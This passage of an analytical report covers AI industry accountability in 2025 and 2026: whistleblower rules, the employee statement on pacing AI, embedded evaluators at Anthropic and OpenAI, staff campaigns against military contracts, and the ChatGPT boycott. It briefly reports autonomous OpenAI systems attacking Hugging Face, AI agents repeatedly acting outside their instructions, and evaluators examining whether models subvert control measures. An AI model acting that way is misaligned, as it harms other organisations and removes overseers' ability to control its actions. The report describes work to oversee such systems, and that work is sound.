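The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, give each person who reports one monthly updates on the investigation, and brief officers and directors every quarter. When AIWI compared these duties with OpenAI's policy, it found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly briefings, an annual notice of employees' rights, or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things without writing them into the policy.

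Protection for reports made inside the company is important. AIWI cites research finding that in more than nine out of ten retaliation cases brought against companies under federal whistleblower laws, the employee had raised the concern internally. The Supreme Court has ruled, however, that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main federal law covering financial whistleblowers, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only internally.

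SB 53 is narrower than the Right to Warn letter, however. It does not protect an employee who goes to the public, the press or an independent expert. It also does not cover, for example, an engineer outside the safety teams who sees something alarming. OpenAI appears to let any employee raise these concerns through its anonymous channel, which goes further than the law requires.

Legislators probably also did more than AIWI to bring about OpenAI's longer policy. OpenAI dated it 12 January 2026, eleven days after SB 53 took effect, and named the act in it.

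### Pacing the Frontier

In the summer of 2026, autonomous AI systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The details shook the AI field, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They also exposed a weakness in external testing, which usually took place shortly before a model's release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the London-based evaluation group Apollo Research, argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

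AI company employees published their largest collective statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. It eventually had 1,171 signatories. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

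*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the statement's signatories wanted the option to slow down in case it became necessary. They did not ask any company to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

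Many managers signed this letter alongside employees, whereas employees who signed letters against their companies' military contracts were opposing their managers. The request also went to a government, and nobody threatened an employer, so this was lobbying. The signers' companies had reason to want it, because a chief executive who fears falling behind gains from a rule that slows every competitor at once.

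Even so, it probably made later demands on the companies easier, because employees and outsiders could ask the senior leaders who had signed it what they were doing about the possible need to slow development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He also wanted the companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

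Current staff also wrote more freely than the Right to Warn letter might have anticipated. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment, signed with his name and job, that the world was "locked in a deadly race". The chief scientist had signed the same page, which makes it easier to speak this openly.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and the September pledges

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. He accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

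Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). His agreement made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

Within days, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every frontier developer let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company with continuing, "employee-like" access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei gives the evaluators three jobs: checking whether a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of its models and of the processes that train them. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks,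 and said that Anthropic was committing to the step immediately, regardless of what others did.

On 12 September other chief executives endorsed the call to pace development. Altman promised that independent evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI as well. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge is much weaker than Altman's, because a company can work with an evaluator without giving it employee-like access.

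### What prompted the pledges

Altman made his promise four days after Coxon resigned. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post, which the chief executives' statements then increased. The resignation may have prompted the pledges, but they had several other possible causes.

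The Hugging Face attack and the incidents that followed it are the most likely cause of the calls for a slowdown. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the calls to those incidents combined with an apparent acceleration in AI progress. She notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Slowing a training run costs a company more than publishing an essay, which suggests that the incidents had changed what executives believed.

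Some executives already held these views. Amodei had signed the July statement six weeks before Coxon resigned. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had been working inside Anthropic since 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic was therefore extending something it had already started, and Amodei is unlikely to have conceived the whole plan in the days after the resignation.

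Companies may also have wanted to influence or prevent legislation. In the model by Egorov and Harstad described earlier, firms regulate themselves to avoid public rules when a regulator is active, and a voluntary accord with the White House looks like an example. Amodei's conduct fits this explanation less well, because he has since called for legislation, including a legal limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. The midterm elections on 3 November gave politicians a reason to respond to public alarm and gave companies a reason to act first. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it beyond the timing.

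Rivalry helps explain Altman's promise in particular. Refusing would have looked terrible because Anthropic had just committed itself and OpenAI's systems had caused the incident that made evaluators seem necessary.

Coxon probably affected when the executives spoke and how many people listened, but the incidents and work already under way had more influence than he did on the remedy they chose. He resigned alone, with no organisation behind him to check what the companies did next, so journalists, evaluators and newsletter writers did the checking.

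### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, about a month after the pledge, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to Сизов's Ukrainian report on the arrangement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), people were by then discovering a new case of AI agents acting outside their instructions every week or two.

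Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams had. It encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR would publish its own assessments, and Anthropic gave up any right to block them. Anthropic could still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

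These terms come close to the pledge, and METR has shown that it will publish unwelcome findings. On 5 November it released the results of its unpaid work inside Anthropic since August. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but says that they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

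Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When METR reviewed the risk report, Anthropic could remove any information that was not public, a broader rule than the one announced in October. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them. METR's next reports will show whether the October rule's narrower categories make a difference.

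Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought the rules governing accountants would disqualify many METR employees from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also argued that the team was too small and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time, and thought the proposal looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

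METR's November findings weaken the harshest version of this criticism, because friendship did not stop it from questioning Anthropic's risk report. The objection about power is harder to answer. Amodei's comparison fails because Anthropic can tell METR to leave, while a bank cannot do that to its supervisor. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

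### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took a month longer. On 16 November it presented agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research had the largest role whose size is known. It said in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. They would check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use of the models, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it.

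METR's assignment was to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR could set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI also had a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor models for bad behaviour.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to review OpenAI's alignment tests during a six-week pilot starting in early December. Its staff could see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would help monitor and debug training, and its findings were mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's role seemed a lot like contract work to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*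 (Mowshowitz, 2026) also relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

The table sets the pledge beside the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| | Amodei's pledge, September | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A team of outside evaluators | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI must approve |
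| Duration | Ongoing | Ongoing, under the pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Scope | Safety commitments, incidents, models and training | Models, safety practices and incidents | Whether models subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Contact with staff | Like an employee's | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI joins in before substantive talks with others | Works on site; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
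| Control over publication | Left open | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, before critics did, that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

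Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. An employee who wanted to warn an assessor would therefore have to do so largely through the company. This looks like the problem that the Right to Warn signatories complained about in 2024.

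OpenAI says in its defence that the embedded evaluations are pilots and that nobody has yet set standards for them. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to specific safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

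OpenAI brought in four groups with different skills, and Apollo's and METR's assignments extend to training, where testing of finished models had failed. An assessor with a precise question and the right data may well learn more than one with general permission to look around. Mowshowitz called the four groups good choices and pointed out that OpenAI was doing this voluntarily.

But he also concluded that it had not done what Altman promised, and he was right. OpenAI's announcement presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge of 12 September. The programme probably does meet the accord, but the accord is weaker than the pledge, so OpenAI could describe a partial retreat as compliance. The assignments it announced also leave out checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which was one of the evaluators'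 main jobs in Amodei's proposal.

Under the pilot's terms, Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model's release under the 2025 settlement. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. This could matter beyond the pilot because the committee's part-time members will have a technical opinion that does not come from the executives whose decisions they review.

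### Who can see the evidence

Both companies still control how much of the evidence the public sees, and by December politicians had begun to object. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research. White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers (White, 2026). She accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

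Anthropic's argument against publishing the report has some force, since publishing a faster way to build AI would work against pacing the frontier. It is a much weaker reason not to show the report to a few legislators in confidence, which Byrne (2026) requested the same day. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and gave the company until 11 December to supply a copy.

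## Google and Microsoft staff against military and surveillance contracts

Google employees won the first large campaign against a military AI contract in 2018, when the company agreed to leave the Pentagon's Project Maven and promised not to build AI for weapons. By spring 2026, Google had dropped the promise and agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Microsoft resisted months of protest over its work for the Israeli military. It cut off a small part of that work in September 2025, after newspapers reported that an intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance.

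### Project Maven

In Project Maven, the US Department of Defense used AI to analyse drone video. Google supplied machine learning software that helped identify and track objects, according to CNET's *Project Maven*. The military used the analysis in its process for selecting targets, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

About 3,100 employees had signed a protest letter by April 2018, and nearly 4,000 by May. They asked Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against military work. About a dozen resigned, which Gizmodo (2018) described as the first known mass resignations at Google over one of its business decisions. One who left complained about how the company had treated people's concerns.

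Google partly met the protesters' demands. It would finish the contract but not renew it, Digital Trends reported. In June Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue. These included weapons, technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, according to Data Center Dynamics. Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training, so the staff did not get the general ban they had asked for. The pledge was a written policy, the second of the five levels of concession.

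Staff pressure is by far the most likely cause of Google's decision, because executives had been defending the contract and had no other obvious reason to give it up. The immediate cost was also small. Google's head of cloud computing had told staff the contract was worth $9 million, although leaked emails later showed executives expected it to grow.

The campaign changed Google's conduct but did not stop Project Maven, because the Pentagon found other suppliers. The military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

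### Google drops its pledge

According to The Next Web, Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract over the next few years and later supplied Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel. On 4 February 2025, it removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. In a blog post, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

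The pledge had lasted less than seven years, and in that time Google's employees had lost much of the power they had used to win it. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that after the protests Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs across the industry then made workers more afraid of losing their jobs, and executives began to hope that AI could replace some engineers. A Google DeepMind researcher said that staff had never had very direct leverage, but had pointed out problems and made controversial projects difficult enough that the company no longer thought them worthwhile.

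### Project Nimbus and the 2024 dismissals

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government entities. Google has said the contract is not aimed at secret or especially sensitive military work connected with weapons or spying. But training materials that The Intercept published in 2022 showed that Israeli departments, including the defence ministry, could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking.

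Some employees of both companies opposed Nimbus from the start, and their campaign, No Tech for Apartheid, grew after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. On 16 April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, including the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine. Google fired 28 people the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count. Google said they had disrupted colleagues' work, while the organisers said some of those fired had only been standing nearby. Google kept the contract.

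Both sides had changed their tactics since 2018. The Maven protesters mostly signed letters, and a few resigned, so Google lost people it wanted to keep. The Nimbus protesters occupied offices, which gave Google a reason to fire them that did not depend on their views. Google also had more to lose by giving in. It could let the Maven contract expire, but ending Nimbus early would have broken that contract's terms.

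### Microsoft cuts off an intelligence unit

Microsoft sells the Israeli defence ministry software, professional services, Azure cloud computing and AI services, including translation. In February 2025 AP reported on how the Israeli military was using Microsoft's technology in the war. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, demanded that Microsoft end the work, with support from outside activists. By late September a dozen employees had been fired or arrested after protests, according to The New Arab.

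Microsoft (2025) responded in May with the results of an internal review and fact-finding by an unnamed outside firm. After interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, the company said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken its terms of service. It also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, which weakens the finding.

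In the same statement, Microsoft defended its relationship with the ministry as a standard commercial one and said it had long helped protect Israel from cyberattacks, as it did for many governments. It had also given emergency help to find hostages after the attack of 7 October 2023, approving some of the Israeli government's requests and refusing others.

On 6 August The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store and process huge numbers of intercepted phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate and said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use.

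Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report. The evidence concerned the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. To protect customers' privacy, investigators had looked only at Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and had not opened the ministry's files. Smith thanked The Guardian because some of its sources outside Microsoft knew things that the company could not find out without breaking its commitments to customers.

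Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions used by one unit, including some cloud storage and AI services. It kept its cybersecurity work for Israel and the rest of its business with the ministry. A member of No Azure for Apartheid told The Verge that "the vast majority" of the contract remained intact, and promised to continue until Microsoft met all the group's demands. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups published a letter urging the company to avoid contributing to rights abuses.

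Microsoft went further than Google did over Nimbus by withdrawing a service that a military customer was already using. Whether this protected any Palestinians is less clear. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. If it did, the campaign moved the surveillance to another supplier, much as Maven continued without Google.

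### Two letters against the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the same demands. It had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that almost 400 of the signatories were Google employees when the total was just over 450.

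More than 100 of Google's AI staff also asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to apply Anthropic's limits to Gemini, The Decoder reported. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. A coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft made a similar request, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

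Executives often excuse taking a contract by saying that a competitor will take it if they refuse. The cross-company letter was a clever answer because employees of both competitors asked them to refuse together. It failed within days, when OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. Google employees were then asking their company to give up work that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to do.

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to reject a classified contract that Google was negotiating. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wanted Google to refuse all classified work, which went further than the February letter. The next day, news came out that Google had signed the deal. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, roughly a quarter of the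 Maven total, although Google had far more employees than in 2018.

The organisers had little time and poor information. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google never clearly informed its staff that it was negotiating the contract or had signed it, and that many still did not know about it a week later. Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

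Under the contract, Google's AI "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Turner wrote that Google has no veto over how the Pentagon uses its models. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that if a model's safeguards block something lawful that the government wants to do, Google must remove them. He also thought OpenAI's contract gave somewhat more protection against surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of it.

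Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A spokeswoman said the company was part of a broad group of companies supporting national security and remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google could also point to the risk of refusing, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products.

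The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with Google and seven other companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", saying this would help turn the military into an "AI-first fighting force". From its point of view, a supplier that forbids particular lawful uses is making decisions that belong to elected governments. This is a reasonable objection to companies setting military policy, but it depends on the law being adequate. Nolan reports that officials can legally buy data about Americans from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance in practice.

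The Pentagon also had eight suppliers, so it could do without any one of them. In June a Google director resigned over the military contracts, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*), but Google kept the deal.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In early May 2026, DeepMind's London staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The CWU said that 98% had voted in favour, but *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) makes clear that only CWU members at DeepMind took part. The vote therefore revealed little about what other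 staff thought.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). A CWU official complained that Google had sent human resources staff who treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google said it had acted in good faith. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that about 1,000 people would be covered and that organisers expected a vote in the coming months.

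Google's strongest defence is legal. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the company argues that the union could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. British law supports much of this argument, since compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holiday unless the two sides agree to more. The unions could win the ballot and still have no right to negotiate over the Pentagon contract. They might do better with the demand for a right to refuse work, which is closer to an ordinary employment term.

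A recognised union would still make it easier for researchers to act together. Staff have considered "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work likely to improve Gemini significantly. Steinhorn argues that this gives them leverage because DeepMind worries about losing its researchers and would struggle to replace them. Her account relies on union supporters, one of whom, Sofia Liguori, said a strike was not close.

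Before resigning, Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, tried to raise her concerns internally. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a meeting. A senior manager refused, and the company deleted links she had shared that contained the word "genocide". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October.

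Liguori then broke a lifelong promise not to criticise Google, which was part of her employment contract. Other researchers protested that the clause could also silence warnings about AI risks, and Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). In early November, about two weeks after Liguori resigned, an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it. OpenAI made a similar concession in 2024, when the press exposed its exit agreements. These concessions required almost nothing of either company, and Google has not given up any military work in response to Liguori's resignation.

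### Why evidence of a breach worked

Microsoft dealt with the same customer, war and protesters in May and September 2025 but reached different decisions. The main change was the evidence. In the spring, critics mostly argued that it was wrong to serve a military that was killing civilians, and Microsoft could reply that it had found no proof of harm. In August, The Guardian identified a particular unit and a use that Microsoft's terms already prohibited. If Microsoft had done nothing, customers would have had reason to doubt its other privacy promises. Smith told staff that protecting privacy had business value.

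Evidence of a breach also made it easier for Microsoft to concede. The company could disable a few subscriptions without taking a position on the war or agreeing that it should stop selling to armies, and it kept most of the contract.

No Azure for Apartheid gave its own protests more of the credit, noting that Microsoft had acted less than a month after a sit-in in Smith's office. Smith had an obvious reason not to credit people Microsoft had fired. Microsoft opened the second review before the sit-in, so the sit-in cannot have prompted it. But the protests probably made the issue harder to drop, since Smith announced the decision in a message to employees and acknowledged that many of them cared about it.

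Maven shows that campaigners can win without evidence that a customer broke a company's rules. Google had no rule against weapons work in 2018, and the protesters won with a moral argument because thousands of employees backed it, some were ready to leave, and the contract was small. The outcome seems to depend on how much a company expects to lose by refusing campaigners' demands compared with giving in. Proof that a customer has broken the rules increases the expected loss from refusing and often reduces the loss from giving in.

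Evidence does not always lead a company to cut off a customer. Breese cites reports that the Israeli defence ministry used Google's tools to identify and monitor Palestinians, yet Google did not cut it off. Those reports were less specific than The Guardian's about which service was involved and which rule the ministry had broken. The contract probably mattered more, since Google had agreed not to deny its services to particular parts of the Israeli government.

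Campaigners would find it even harder to use Microsoft's example against Google's Pentagon deal. Google has deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and the contract permits any lawful use, so the Pentagon has few restrictions to breach. Reporters would also have to find out what the Pentagon was doing on a classified network.

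## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after the Trump administration had moved to blacklist Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Over the next few days Americans deleted ChatGPT at several times the usual rate, and Anthropic's Claude overtook it in the US app rankings. QuitGPT, a boycott campaign that had started in January, soon claimed 2.5 million supporters. OpenAI tightened the contract's wording on surveillance within three days, but it did not cancel the deal, and ChatGPT kept growing.

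### Why Anthropic refused

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to drop Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that he supported foreign intelligence work and partly autonomous weapons but thought current AI too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. Officials can already buy Americans' data without a warrant, so a contract that allowed every lawful use would allow much of the surveillance he feared.

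The Pentagon then carried out its threat to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Amodei said the government had never done to an American company. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts have split over them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considers a rehearing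 likely.

### What QuitGPT counted

Dozens of left-leaning activists in their teens and twenties launched QuitGPT in late January, Attack of the Fanboy reports. Public records had shown that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. In February QuitGPT promised to stop once OpenAI's executives committed to end all donations to Trump, Republicans and the tech industry's political committees. After the Pentagon deal, the organisers added a demand that OpenAI refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

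The campaign's totals included people who had not cancelled a subscription. In February it claimed 700,000 supporters, but only about 17,000 people had pledged on its website to cancel their subscriptions, Futurism reported. By the first days of March the total had reached 1.5 million, which, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, included people who had cancelled, shared boycott messages on social media or signed up on the website. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that the total was 2.5 million about a week after the deal and still included people who had only shared news of the boycott. Someone who had never used ChatGPT could therefore be counted. Some reporters missed this, and The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* describes all 2.5 million as users who had already left.

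The organisers later gave a much lower estimate of cancellations. Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information, interviewed them for *Raving Against the Machine*. They said that four and a half million people had joined and that the campaign had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations, less than 5% of the number who joined. They also said this had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. Psst.org had not verified the figures, and OpenAI has no public share price to check the claimed loss against.

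### What happened to ChatGPT's users

Better evidence comes from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before, as Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. From then until 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. US downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, while Claude's rose 51% on the Saturday. On 2 March, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

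The change in use was less dramatic than these percentages suggest. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls, which could be small even after a fourfold increase. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on the Saturday but were only 2% below the previous week, so most of that fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on the Monday. Lee also notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's.

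Claude's rise had also begun before the dispute came to a head. It ranked 124th in Apple's US App Store on 28 January and had climbed about 100 places by 22 February. The refusal then lifted it to number one, where it stayed for at least four days. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that ChatGPT was second.

Lee's figures end on 3 March, too early to tell how many people came back. Over the rest of the year ChatGPT's audience grew:

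- about 900 million weekly users in February, up from 800 million the previous October, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026);
- a billion monthly app users in May, by the Sensor Tower estimate in Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*;
- a billion active users across all OpenAI's products by the summer, CTV News reported;
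- 1.2 billion weekly users by 2 November, according to Sacra, an investment research site.

OpenAI missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but the boycott was not the cause because QuitGPT did not exist yet. The user totals are too large to show whether a few hundred thousand people left for good, although a lasting loss of tens of millions would probably have been visible.

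### How much money was at stake

QuitGPT's claimed total of 2.5 million was 0.28% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*. The standard subscription cost $20 a month.

If one in ten of the 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 250,000 subscribers, or 0.5% of the total, and $60 million a year. At the organisers' own estimate of 200,000 cancellations, the loss would have been $48 million a year. Even if all 2.5 million had been paying customers who cancelled permanently, OpenAI would have lost 5% of its subscribers and $600 million a year.

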